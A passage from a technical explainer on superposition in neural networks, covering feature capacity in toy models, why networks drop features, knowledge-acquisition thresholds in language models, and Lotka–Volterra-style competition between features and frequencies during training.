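This gives λ = 1.44 and capacities of about 0.59 and 0.41. At these capacities, both features have a marginal loss reduction of 2 × 1.44², or about 4.1. The first feature's is 18 even with a whole dimension, so it keeps that dimension. The fourth feature's is only 0.32 at zero capacity, so it gets none.

The layer's second and third vectors lie along the same line, with squared lengths of 0.85 and 0.59. The total loss is about 2.6, compared with 5.2 if the network gave one dimension each to the two most important features.

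| Kurtosis k | Activation probability p | λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 1/3 or more | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 43 | 0.023 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Very large | Near 0 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

When the kurtosis k is 3 or less, only the two most important features get any capacity. With these importances, that remains true until k reaches 3.5, because diminishing returns are at first too weak to offset the difference between importances of 1 and 0.8. The fourth feature starts to get capacity at k = 35 and has about 0.01 at k = 43. As k grows further, features that share dimensions approach capacities proportional to their importance, so the fourth's capacity approaches a tenth of the second's.

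Kurtosis depends on how a feature's nonzero values are distributed as well as on sparsity. If they are spread evenly between a negative and a positive limit, k is 9/(5p), which equals 3 at p = 0.6 instead of one third. Shi and colleagues caution against applying the threshold of 3 to other models, because it depends on this model's loss and on features that average zero. The ReLU toy model has a different loss, and its features are never negative.

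### Comparing the two models

Scherlis and colleagues also drew a phase diagram for the quadratic model with six features in three dimensions, where five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. At k = 9, their formulas give the sixth feature a fraction of a dimension when V is between about 0.36 and 1.8. It gets no capacity below this range and a whole dimension above it. At k = 43, the range widens to between 0.08 and 2.3. At k = 3, it shrinks to the single point V = 1, where the sixth feature jumps from no capacity to a whole dimension as V increases.

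Trained networks matched this diagram well. The same general pattern appeared when a ReLU or a GeLU (a smoothed version of the ReLU) replaced squaring in both the network and the target. In every case, the transition was sharp for dense features and more gradual for sparse ones.

In the region where features share capacity, a feature's capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 with its importance in the quadratic model, but stays close to 1/2 over a large region in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, presumably because the feature is in an antipodal pair. A rule based on small transfers of capacity is less informative for the toy model, since the network mostly switches between a few geometric arrangements.

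With six features in three dimensions, the toy model can keep a feature in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. The two-feature calculation suggests why. Three antipodal pairs hold all six features. If the important feature had a dimension to itself, the other five would have to share two dimensions, which hold only four features as pairs. Dropping the fifth would add p/3 − p²/4 to the loss, whereas keeping the important feature in its pair adds (1 + V)p²/6. Of these arrangements, the three pairs give the lower loss until V reaches 2/p − 2.5, which is nearly 200 at p = 0.01.

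Scherlis and colleagues did not see this effect with six features in five dimensions. There the network needs only one pair, and two of the less important features can form it. An important feature's capacity therefore depends partly on what would happen to the other features.

When the features are identical and k is above 3, the quadratic model gives each one the same capacity, m/n. It therefore cannot explain the ReLU networks in which Guo and colleagues found that some of 10,000 identical features had almost no length.

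### Importance that depends on context

In both models each feature has a fixed importance, but in a real network a feature may matter only in some contexts. A small experiment in the forum post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether two features can share a dimension more easily if they never matter at the same time. The experiment used 20 features in 10 dimensions. On each input, either the first ten features or the last ten, chosen at random, had an importance of zero. All the features remained independent, so the input contained no information about which half mattered.

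Models trained with importances that varied by context looked much like models with fixed importances. They represented about 16 to 18 features, and features that mattered at the same time overlapped as readily as features that mattered at different times. The comparison was visual and used three training runs of each version, but the result follows from the loss. If the context is independent of the feature values, the expected loss weights each feature's error by its average importance. A feature that doesn't matter on a given input can still be present and interfere with the reading of one that does.

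The result changed when the random choice set the features themselves to zero. The model then represented all 20 features, and those from the same half did not interfere with one another. Sharing was easier because features from different halves were never present together.

### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Elhage and colleagues tested how frequency affects the arrangement of five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature is present 5% of the time, their vectors form a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed how often one feature was present and kept the other four at 5%.

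As one feature in the pentagon became more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it, giving it more room, and as it became rarer, they moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed. The rare feature's vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

Neighbouring features in a pentagon overlap positively, which helps to explain these movements. A feature that is present alone can still disturb its neighbours' readings, so the expected damage is proportional to how often it is present. Moving its neighbours away therefore lowers the loss when the feature becomes more frequent, while if it becomes rarer, they can move closer to it and further from one another.

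Neighbouring features can still disturb the rare feature's reading as often as before, while the benefit of representing it falls with its frequency. Two antipodal pairs avoid all errors on inputs with only one of their four features present, and at some point this benefit outweighs the loss of the fifth feature. A rare feature in an antipodal pair does not face the same pressure, so its share of capacity depends on the arrangement it is in.

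Gradient descent had difficulty finding the best solutions in this experiment, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The other runs showed how the losses of the pentagon and the two pairs changed with the feature's frequency. The two loss curves crossed where the best arrangement changed, which confirmed a first-order phase change. Near that point, a very small change in one feature's frequency determines whether the best solution represents it at all.

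## Why some features are dropped entirely

Networks seem to drop the least valuable features in some cases but not in others. In the quadratic model, the dropped feature was the least important of the four, and in the pentagon it was the rarest of the five. But networks also drop features exactly as important and as frequent as the ones they keep, and in one experiment a network dropped its most frequent features.

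### Ten thousand identical features

Guo and colleagues studied 10,000 identical features, each present in 0.5% of inputs with a random value between 0 and 2. When the layer was narrow, it represented some of the features and dropped the rest.

Within each group, vector lengths were nearly equal, and so were the biases. The represented group grew steadily as the layers got wider, and it contained all 10,000 features at widths of 350 or more.

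To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use a formula that ignores vectors of negligible length:

R = (Σ_i n_i)² / Σ_i n_i²

If 3,000 vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, R is 3,000. In the trained networks, R was larger than m at every width, so even the networks that dropped most of their features used superposition.

A network with m dimensions reduces its error by representing more than m features when the features are sparse. If m features each have their own dimension and each is active with probability p, adding another feature in the opposite direction to one of them (an antipodal pair) removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p². At p = 0.005, the error removed is about 200 times the error added.

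### The critical width

Interference builds up as the network represents more features. To find where the gain stops, Guo and colleagues assume that R features have vectors of equal length, spread as evenly as possible, and that the others have none. They also treat the total interference in each reading as normally distributed. For sparse features in a fairly wide layer, the expected squared errors are then

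dropped feature: 4p/3

represented feature: (2p²/3)(R/m) ln(1/p)

A dropped feature's error does not depend on the layer's width. A represented feature's error grows with the number of represented features, R, because each additional feature interferes with the others, and it shrinks as the layer gets wider.

The total loss is lowest when a represented feature has half the error of a dropped one. At p = 0.005, a dropped feature has an error of about 0.0067. Representing one more feature at this minimum would reduce that feature's error to about 0.0033, but its interference would add about 0.0033 in total to the errors of the other represented features, leaving the total loss unchanged.

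Solving for R gives R = m/(p ln(1/p)). The network represents all n features once the width reaches

m* = E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of features present in an input. For 10,000 features with 50 present, m* is about 265.

At a width of about 132, a network that represented every feature would have as much error on each one as if it had dropped that feature. Between 132 and 265, representing every feature would give each a smaller error than dropping it, but the total loss is lower if the network drops some. A feature can therefore get no capacity even though the network could reconstruct it fairly well, because representing it would raise the loss on the other features by more than it would lower the loss on that one.

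The critical width depends mainly on how many features are present at once. Doubling E from 50 to 100 raises m* from 265 to about 460. Increasing the total number of features tenfold while E stays at 50 raises m* only to about 380. Up to a constant factor, the same expression gives the number of measurements needed in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

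The formula predicts the scaling correctly but not the exact width, since the trained networks needed more than 265 dimensions. For feature values of the form used here, it also implies that greater variability raises the critical width, but in the trained networks greater variability lowered it. Guo and colleagues predict both trends correctly when they calculate the loss numerically instead of using the simplified formula. They also found that the critical width rises when the number of features present varies more from one input to the next.

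### Why a feature gets nothing rather than a little

The break-even argument explains how many features the network represents, but it assumes that each feature is either fully represented or absent. The network could instead give every feature a shorter vector, or give very short vectors to the features it would otherwise drop.

A short vector is a poor compromise because the toy model uses each vector twice. It writes feature i's value into the layer along W_i and reads it back by projecting onto W_i. If the vector has length s, the feature's own signal is multiplied by s². Interference from the other features is multiplied only by s, because it entered the layer along their full-length vectors. At s = 0.1, the signal falls to 1% of its full strength, but the interference falls only to 10%.

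Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents R features as evenly spread vectors of length 1, and a dropped feature is given a very short vector of length s. Suppose also that the feature's bias keeps its reading above zero, so the ReLU removes nothing. In units of the feature's variance, the stronger signal reduces its error by 2s², while interference increases it by s²R/m. When R is more than twice m, the short vector therefore makes the feature's reconstruction worse than a constant output would. In a layer of 350 dimensions that represents 10,000 features, R is nearly 29 times m. The short vector also disturbs the readings of the other features.

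A sufficiently negative bias lets the ReLU remove the interference, but it also removes the feature's weaker signal. The signal stands out only once the feature's vector is fairly long, so returns increase as the vector first grows, whereas in the quadratic model they diminish when features are sparse.

In the trained networks, the biases of dropped features usually settled slightly below zero. When a feature has a negative bias and a vector of almost zero length, its output is zero on every input, and small changes to its bias do not change the loss. Guo and colleagues note that the best bias would be slightly positive, at the feature's average value, but that the extra error from a negative bias is negligible.

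### Which of the identical features lose

Guo and colleagues state no rule for which features the network drops, but their training procedure leaves few possible causes. Every vector starts with length 1 in a random direction, every bias starts at zero, and each training step uses a new random batch of inputs. The features therefore differ only in their starting directions relative to one another and in the values they take in the batches.

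The number of features a network drops is much more predictable than which ones it drops. When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, the fraction of features represented barely changed. Since the features are interchangeable, each must be equally likely to be dropped before the random draws are made. If a network represents 40% of its features, any given feature has a 60% chance of being dropped.

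The experiments don't separate the effect of the initial directions from that of the batches. Rerunning a network with the same starting weights but different data would show how much those weights alone determine which features are dropped. Starting weights mattered in the networks that Lecomte and colleagues studied.

### Unequal frequencies

When features differ in frequency, which ones the network represents is no longer random. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with activation probabilities that follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. In one series, ε was 0.2 and an input contained ten of the 10,000 features on average. The most frequent feature was present in about 0.5% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.08%.

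Frequent features were more likely to be represented, and as the layer widened, the rarest features were the last to gain vectors. As in the pentagon, the rarer a feature is, the less benefit there is in representing it, but the interference in reading it hardly decreases.

Unequal frequencies raised the critical width, because the last features to gain vectors were rarer than average. Unequal frequencies also lowered the total loss, because the network could give frequent features more capacity. Guo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and measured a variant of capacity based on the squared shadow. By this measure, frequent features had more capacity than rare ones. But among represented features, the frequent ones had slightly shorter vectors, so length alone is a poor guide to how much capacity a feature has.

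The sharp division between represented and dropped features does not appear under every distribution. With one feature present on average, the division remained clear up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, vector lengths declined smoothly from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even in narrow layers.

### When the most frequent features lose

*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) reported that when all features were equally important, the network dropped the most frequent ones and represented the rarer ones, mostly in superposition. This small experiment, posted on a forum, used five features with different activation probabilities in two dimensions and ran each setting with eight random seeds. Jain had expected otherwise and offered no explanation.

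Readers suggested two explanations for why a network might drop a frequent feature. One was that frequent features take the most capacity to represent, so the network can fit in several rarer features instead. The other was that the bias can stand in for a feature that is nearly always present. The formulas for two features in one dimension support both explanations.

The error from dropping a feature, p/3 − p²/4, rises with p until p reaches 2/3. It then falls, because the feature's average value is a better guess when the feature is always present than when it is often absent. Dropping a feature that is always present therefore produces the same error as dropping one that is present a third of the time.

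Interference keeps growing as a feature becomes more frequent. The loss of an antipodal pair, p_1p_2/3, is five times as high when one feature's partner is always present as when it is present 20% of the time. Beyond a certain point, a more frequent feature brings less benefit and causes more interference.

Suppose two dimensions are available for five features. One feature is always present, and the other four are each active with probability q. Three simple arrangements have the following total losses.

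| Arrangement | Loss at q = 0.2 | Loss at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the frequent feature; pair the other four | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Give the frequent feature its own dimension; pair two others and drop two | 0.127 | 0.065 |
| Pair the frequent feature with one other; pair two others and drop one | 0.137 | 0.068 |

At q = 0.2, the network does best by dropping the frequent feature. At q = 0.1, it does better to keep it and drop two of the rarer ones. The switch comes at q ≈ 0.155, because dropping the rarer features hurts performance less as they become rarer. Other arrangements might do slightly better than these three, but the comparison still shows that the most frequent feature can be the one dropped, even when all features are equally important.

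This probably explains the conflict between the two experiments. All the features in Guo and colleagues' power-law series were very sparse, so a feature's variance was almost proportional to its frequency, and dropping the most frequent feature raised the loss about six times as much as dropping the rarest. Jain's post doesn't give the activation probabilities, but the result makes sense if some were high. If so, dividing them all by 20 should make the network drop the rarest features instead.

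Jain accepted that the bias might play a part, but was puzzled that the effect appeared only when the features were equally important. Importance can reverse the outcome because it multiplies the error from dropping a feature. In the runs where the most frequent features were also the most important, the network gave them their own dimensions.

In both experiments, unequal frequencies made it harder to represent every feature. Jain's network never represented all five features when their frequencies differed, but Jain does not say in the post whether the average frequency was the same as in the equal-frequency comparison.

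### Changing the loss

Whether a network drops features also depends on how the loss treats large errors. Suppose a network can either reconstruct one of two features perfectly and make an error of 1 on the other, or make an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring one feature gives the lower loss. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so representing both features imperfectly gives the lower loss.

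Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested this in a network that must compute the ReLU of each of its 100 input features using a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature is present 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. If every neuron handles one feature, the network can compute only half the outputs.

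Networks trained on squared error learned 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the other 50, although all 100 had the same statistics. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across the features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the spread of the features' errors by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, this ratio is exactly 1. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the larger exponents. The features dropped under squared error were no harder to compute than the ones learned, since the same network could learn them once the exponent changed.

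With the fourth power, the network assigned each feature a combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another, the strongest output was always that of the second feature. The network also reduced its outputs to about 81% of their correct size, which limits interference in the outputs of absent features.

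The evidence for computation in superposition had been disputed. Braun and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the task in 2025, and their network, trained on squared error, achieved a lower loss than seemed possible with 50 features. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced this advantage instead to the network's residual connection, which carries the input around the neurons to the output. Because of the way the network encoded its input, this connection mixed the features, which unintentionally changed the target that the neurons had to match. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

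Heimersheim worked on both the critique and the later experiment, which left out the residual connection. The evidence now suggests that the original network did not compute in superposition, but that the networks trained with larger exponents probably do.

It is less clear why squared error leads to the half-and-half solution. The published errors for individual features cover only inputs where the feature is positive, so they leave out the interference that appears in a feature's output when that feature is absent. We can't tell from them whether ignoring half the features gives the lowest possible squared error or is just where training tends to stop.

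Guo and colleagues trained networks with plain squared error on equally important features, and the networks represented more features than dimensions at every width. Linda's forum post therefore goes too far in drawing the broader conclusion that squared error is unusually bad for training any toy model of superposition.

The position of the ReLU may explain the difference. In the toy model, it comes after the features have been read back, where it can remove interference from the outputs. In the network with 50 neurons, it comes before the final linear step, so nothing removes the interference that this step produces. Sharing therefore increases the loss more, and the squared-error penalty for the large errors on ignored features is not enough to outweigh that increase.

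### Facts that language models don't learn

Language models also learn almost nothing of certain kinds of knowledge below some thresholds. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in varied wording. The researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, trained models of different sizes on the mixture, and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person.

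In one series of experiments, researchers trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on a mixture that included 320,000 biographies. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a critical model size, then quickly rose above 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the training text.

Accuracy also rose abruptly with that share at a fixed model size. The figures below are averages over three runs of a 70-million-parameter model, each trained on 32 billion tokens.

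| Biographies' share of training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens at a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero, even though the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. At 30%, longer training eventually raised accuracy to 40%. The threshold therefore depends partly on training time, but the additional training needed grows very steeply as the share falls.

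Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a knapsack problem, in which a bag of fixed size must be filled with the most valuable goods. When the goods are divisible, the best method is to start with whatever is worth most per unit of space. Here the bag is the amount of information a model can store. A bit used to store a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears in the training text. For web text, each additional bit lowers the loss by less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first.

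A small model achieves its lowest loss by using all its capacity for web text. As its capacity grows, each additional bit used for web text reduces the loss by less, until a bit used for the biographies would reduce it by the same amount. Further capacity then goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. The same comparison of marginal loss reductions gives the common marginal value λ in toy models.

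If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this by training models on 10,000 biographies, split into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. They estimated α at 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so doubling a model's size lowered the required frequency by about 55%.

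The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts if its training data contains fewer. If some biographies are removed but biographies as a whole keep the same share of the text, each remaining one appears more often. In an experiment with Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of them led the model to learn four times as many facts. The remaining facts now appeared often enough to be worth storing, though they were no simpler than before.

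In the knapsack theory, as in the toy model, limited capacity leaves some items unlearned, even though they are no worse than the ones the model learns. But each fact in the knapsack theory takes up its own bits and does not interfere with the others, whereas interference limits the number of features in a layer.

Gu and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the information that the whole model holds about its data, measured in bits, rather than a fraction of a layer's dimensions. They tested what the models could recall and did not look for directions in the models' layers. A model that cannot recall a person's birthplace may still represent the person's name and the city as directions, and lack only the connection between them.

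## How features gain and lose ground during training

When several features are equally worth representing, the loss largely determines how many of them a layer keeps, but the course of training determines which ones. This is easiest to see in a linear version of the toy model, where one equation gives the rate at which each embedding vector grows or shrinks. The equation has the same form as a standard model of competing species.

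### The growth equation

Take the toy model without its ReLU and bias, so that its output is WᵀWx. Assume that the features are independent, average to zero and have variance 1. For these inputs, the earlier sum of feature benefit and interference is the exact expected loss:

L = Σ_i I_i (1 − n_i)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For feature i's vector, this gives

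dW_i/dt = 4I_i(1 − n_i)W_i − 2 Σ_{j≠i} (I_i + I_j)(W_i · W_j)W_j

The first term lengthens W_i until its squared length n_i reaches 1. The second term reduces the overlap between W_i and every other vector. Each overlap is weighted by the importance of both features because it causes errors in reading both.

The squared length changes at the rate 2W_i · dW_i/dt. If θ_ij is the angle between two vectors, (W_i · W_j)² equals n_i n_j cos²θ_ij, so

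dn_i/dt = n_i [8I_i(1 − n_i) − 4 Σ_{j≠i} (I_i + I_j) cos²θ_ij n_j]

The bracket is the growth rate of n_i divided by n_i. If it equals 2, n_i is growing at twice its current size per unit of training time. With the angles held fixed, the bracket also equals −4∂L/∂n_i, which is four times the feature's marginal loss reduction. A vector therefore lengthens only while extra length would lower the total loss.

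### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe how species that need the same resources affect one another's growth. For two species, they are

dN_1/dt = r_1 N_1 (1 − N_1 − α_12 N_2)

dN_2/dt = r_2 N_2 (1 − N_2 − α_21 N_1)

N_1 and N_2 are the two populations, each as a fraction of the number that could live there without the other species. r_1 and r_2 are their growth rates when both populations are very small. The competition coefficient α_12 measures how much species 2 slows the growth of species 1, relative to the effect of an equal amount of species 1. *Traveling Wave Solutions of Partial Differential Equations via Neural Networks* (2021) uses these equations, with an added term for movement through space, to study solutions in which one species gradually replaces the other across a territory.

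The competition coefficients, α_12 and α_21, determine which species survive. If both are below 1, the species coexist. If α_12 is below 1 and α_21 is above 1, species 1 eliminates species 2. If both are above 1, the survivor depends on the starting populations.

The toy model's equation takes this form with n_i as the population, 8I_i as the growth rate and

α_ij = ½(1 + I_j/I_i) cos²θ_ij

Perpendicular vectors have a coefficient of zero, so their features do not affect each other's growth. When vectors overlap, the less important feature has the higher coefficient, because lengthening its vector interferes with reading the more important feature. The more important feature's coefficient is never above 1, so the starting lengths never determine which feature wins in this linear model.

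### Two features in one dimension

Suppose feature A has importance 1, feature B has importance 0.5, and the layer has one dimension. The two vectors lie along the same line, so cos²θ is 1 and the equations become

dn_A/dt = 8n_A (1 − n_A − 0.75n_B)

dn_B/dt = 4n_B (1 − n_B − 1.5n_A)

The competition coefficients are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. If B holds the dimension at full length and A's vector is very short, A's growth rate is 8(1 − 0.75) = 2, so A grows. If A holds the dimension and B's vector is very short, B's growth rate is 4(1 − 1.5) = −2, so B shrinks. A therefore excludes B whenever A's vector starts at a nonzero length.

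B's vector can still grow for a while. If the squared lengths n_A and n_B both start at 0.001, the overlap hardly matters at first, and both vectors grow. When n_A reaches 0.1, n_B is about 0.01. n_B peaks at about 0.02, when n_A is about two thirds, and then shrinks towards zero.

The ratio of the two squared lengths shows how fast this happens:

d ln(n_A/n_B)/dt = 4(I_A − I_B)(2 − n_A − n_B)

As long as the squared lengths add up to less than 2, the more important feature gains on the other at a speed that depends on the difference in importance. If the importances were 1 and 0.99, A would still exclude B, but B's final decline would be 50 times slower, and training might well stop before B was fully excluded.

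When two features are equally important, both competition coefficients are 1 and neither feature displaces the other. The ratio of their vectors' squared lengths stays constant, and both vectors stop growing when the squared lengths add up to 1. Squared lengths that start at 0.02 and 0.06 therefore end at 0.25 and 0.75, and many other splits would give the same loss.

### Limits of the equation

The competition coefficients in ecological models are usually constants, but in the toy model they depend on angles that change during training. In a layer with at least two dimensions, the interference term also turns overlapping vectors towards right angles. Take two equally important features whose vectors are 60 degrees apart. If the angle stayed fixed, each would have a competition coefficient of 0.25 and a final squared length of 0.8. Because the vectors can turn, the angle widens to 90 degrees,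 the coefficients fall to zero and both vectors reach full length. Two features may therefore limit each other's growth early in training but not by the end. With more features than dimensions, some overlap and competition remain.

On inputs with only one feature present, the ReLU prevents negative overlaps from causing error, so two features on opposite sides of zero do not slow each other's growth. If A and B start on opposite sides, both grow to full length and the loss on these inputs falls to zero. If they start on the same side, the equations for the linear model apply, and B shrinks towards zero. Gradient flow cannot carry B through zero, because B's vector changes in proportion to its length. B is then lost only because of the sign of a starting weight, even though the network could have represented it without error on these inputs. Real training takes finite, noisy steps and usually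 has more dimensions, which give B's vector other ways to get past A's.

Proportional growth also depends on the toy model using each vector for both writing and reading. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a network in which each trainable weight acts only once. Without superposition, the weight s_i for feature i follows a simpler equation:

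ds_i/dt = c f_i (a_i − s_i)

Here a_i is the correct value of the weight, f_i is the feature's frequency, and c is a constant. A weight that starts at zero begins growing immediately and slows as it nears a_i. But in the linear toy model, a vector of exactly zero length never grows, and a very short one grows slowly.

Changing the optimiser also changes the growth law. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which makes small gradients count for more. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same speed, whatever the size of its gradient. Two equally important features that start with squared lengths of 0.02 and 0.06 in one dimension would then finish at about 0.43 and 0.57, instead of the 0.25 and 0.75 that ordinary gradient descent would give with the same loss and starting weights.

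### Competition between directions and neurons

Researchers have derived Lotka–Volterra equations for other networks too. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (2020) considers a student network that squares its activations and learns to imitate a teacher network. The student starts with strength 1 in every direction of the input, although the teacher may use only a few. With 16 directions, of which the teacher uses one, the student's strength s in the useful direction and its strength u in each of the others follow

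d ln s/dt = 6(1 − s) − 30u

d ln u/dt = 2(1 − s) − 34u

At the start both strengths equal 1, and both shrink, at rates of 30 and 34. The useful direction shrinks because the 15 useless ones make the student's output too large. As the useless directions weaken, the useful one returns to its correct strength of 1. The strength of the useless directions then falls slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to training time, because the pressure on them weakens as they shrink.

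A similar pattern appears in networks with many neurons. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, where the correct output depended on only 20 perpendicular directions. They tracked the average squared length of the neurons' weight vectors, which they call parameter mass.

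In one experiment, the total mass grew quickly until the network's average output was right, and stayed nearly constant from then on. After that, one part of the network could gain mass only if another part lost it. Mass first moved from the 80 irrelevant dimensions into the 20 relevant ones. Within those 20, the neurons that happened to point closest to a target direction turned towards it, and later gained mass as neurons that pointed between targets lost it.

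To explain these shifts, Zhou and colleagues use a pair of equations of the following form, where y is the favoured share of the mass and z is its rival:

dy/dt = y[g(1 − y − Bz) + h(1 − y) − δ]

dz/dt = z[g(1 − y − Bz) − δ]

The same limit on total mass applies to both shares. Its strength is g, and B sets how strongly z counts towards it. The favoured share has an extra advantage h(1 − y). The constant δ represents weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each training step.

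Weight decay excludes the rival faster. Without it, y approaches 1, its advantage shrinks to zero, and z declines only in inverse proportion to time. With g = 10, h = 1 and δ = 0.1, y instead settles at about 0.991, so it keeps a small advantage and z halves roughly every 76 units of time.

The size of the starting weights also matters. Many earlier analyses assumed very small starting weights, which keep the network's output close to zero, so each neuron responds almost only to the target and grows almost independently of the others. Zhou and colleagues start with weights of ordinary size, so every neuron's contribution changes the error that the others must correct. Their proof covers a slightly modified form of gradient flow, but the network in the experiment, trained with ordinary gradient descent, went through the same stages.

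This network has more than enough neurons for its 20 target directions. The competition comes from the loss, which penalises excess total mass. Growth in one part of a network can therefore suppress other parts even when neurons are plentiful.

### Survival of the fittest in modular addition

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* explicitly applies the ecological analogy to networks that learn modular addition. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so with 59 numbers on the clock, 50 + 20 gives 11. The network assigns each number a 128-entry vector and passes the two inputs' vectors through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

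Networks that learn this task arrange the numbers in circles. In one circle, the numbers run in order from 0 to 58, like the hours on a clock. In the others, each number sits two, three or more places further around than the one before. There are 29 circles, each with its own frequency. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so it is a more complex feature than the single directions of the toy model.

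The random starting vectors contain a little of every circle. A circle's signal is the squared size of its contribution to the vectors. By the end of training, three to five circles usually had strong signals and the others had almost none.

Circles with a stronger starting signal were more likely to survive. The researchers ran 50 trials with each of ten sets of starting vectors, varying the network's other starting weights and the data. The correlation between a circle's starting signal and the fraction of trials it survived was 0.85. When they changed one circle's starting signal by hand, the circle survived nearly every time if its signal was far above the average of the rest, and rarely if it was far below.

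Weight decay shrank nearly all signals in the first few steps, but circles whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used the starting signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. However, if three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die is right 83% to 90% of the time. The paper does not report this baseline, so the correlation and the changes made by hand are better evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

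### What the circles compete for

More circles survived as the number of embedding dimensions increased from 16 to 128. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* treats these dimensions as the resource that the circles need. But a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why most circles disappear in the standard network, which has 128 dimensions, because 29 circles at two dimensions each would fit at right angles in 58.

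Weight decay offers a better explanation. Without it, all the circles survived, but the network failed to generalise to sums outside its training data. As weight decay increased from zero, gradually fewer circles survived. In the standard setup, the gradient on the embedding vectors was close to zero after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps, and from then on weight decay was the main influence on the signals.

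Circles probably compete because they all reduce the same error. Once a few strong circles solve the training examples, little error remains, so the gradient is too small to maintain the weaker ones, and weight decay removes them. Weight decay alone would not make circles compete, because it shrinks each one whether or not others are present.

The circles also work in combination. When the researchers kept only one circle of a trained network, it could not do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. However, the network learned the task well with only two circles when the researchers retrained it from the starting values of the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, with all the others removed. When they started from two circles chosen at random instead, the trained network had at least three.

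To describe how the signals change over time, the researchers first fitted an equation inspired by Lotka–Volterra, with products of the signals. It matched the measured rates of change closely, but errors built up quickly when they used it to predict whole trajectories. A linear equation worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of circle i. The coefficient A_ij gives the effect of circle j on circle i, and can be positive or negative. Most of these coefficients could be set to zero without spoiling the fit. Based on the rest, some pairs of circles appeared to help each other, while others appeared to compete.

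The comparison is only weak evidence against Lotka–Volterra competition, because the equation that failed was much broader. It allowed the product of any two signals to affect any circle, giving more than 400 product terms per circle. The competition equations allow only products that include the circle's own signal, so they need 30 coefficients per circle, the same number as the linear equation. The researchers did not report fitting the competition equations.

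Another result does favour the linear equation. The researchers set every circle except one to zero at the start of training, and the network still finished with four circles. If growth were strictly proportional to size, a circle at zero would stay at zero, apart from rounding error. In the linear equation, the constant b_i and the other circles can make it grow again. The researchers trained the networks with a version of Adam, which also weakens the link between size and growth.

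### A race inside each neuron

A later study of the same task, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found frequencies that grow without affecting one another. It used a clock with 23 numbers and a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every number, and both sets of weights can be written as sums of waves with 11 frequencies. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends up with essentially one.

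For each frequency, the input and output waves each have a size and a phase (the position of the wave's peak). A frequency grows fastest when its output phase is twice its input phase. He and colleagues derived equations for early training, assuming very small starting weights and neurons that square their activations. In these equations, a frequency's growth in a neuron depends only on its own sizes and phases in that neuron, not on other frequencies or other neurons.

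One frequency still comes to dominate each neuron, because growth speeds up with size. If the phases already match and the two waves are in the right proportion, the equations reduce to

ds/dt = cs²

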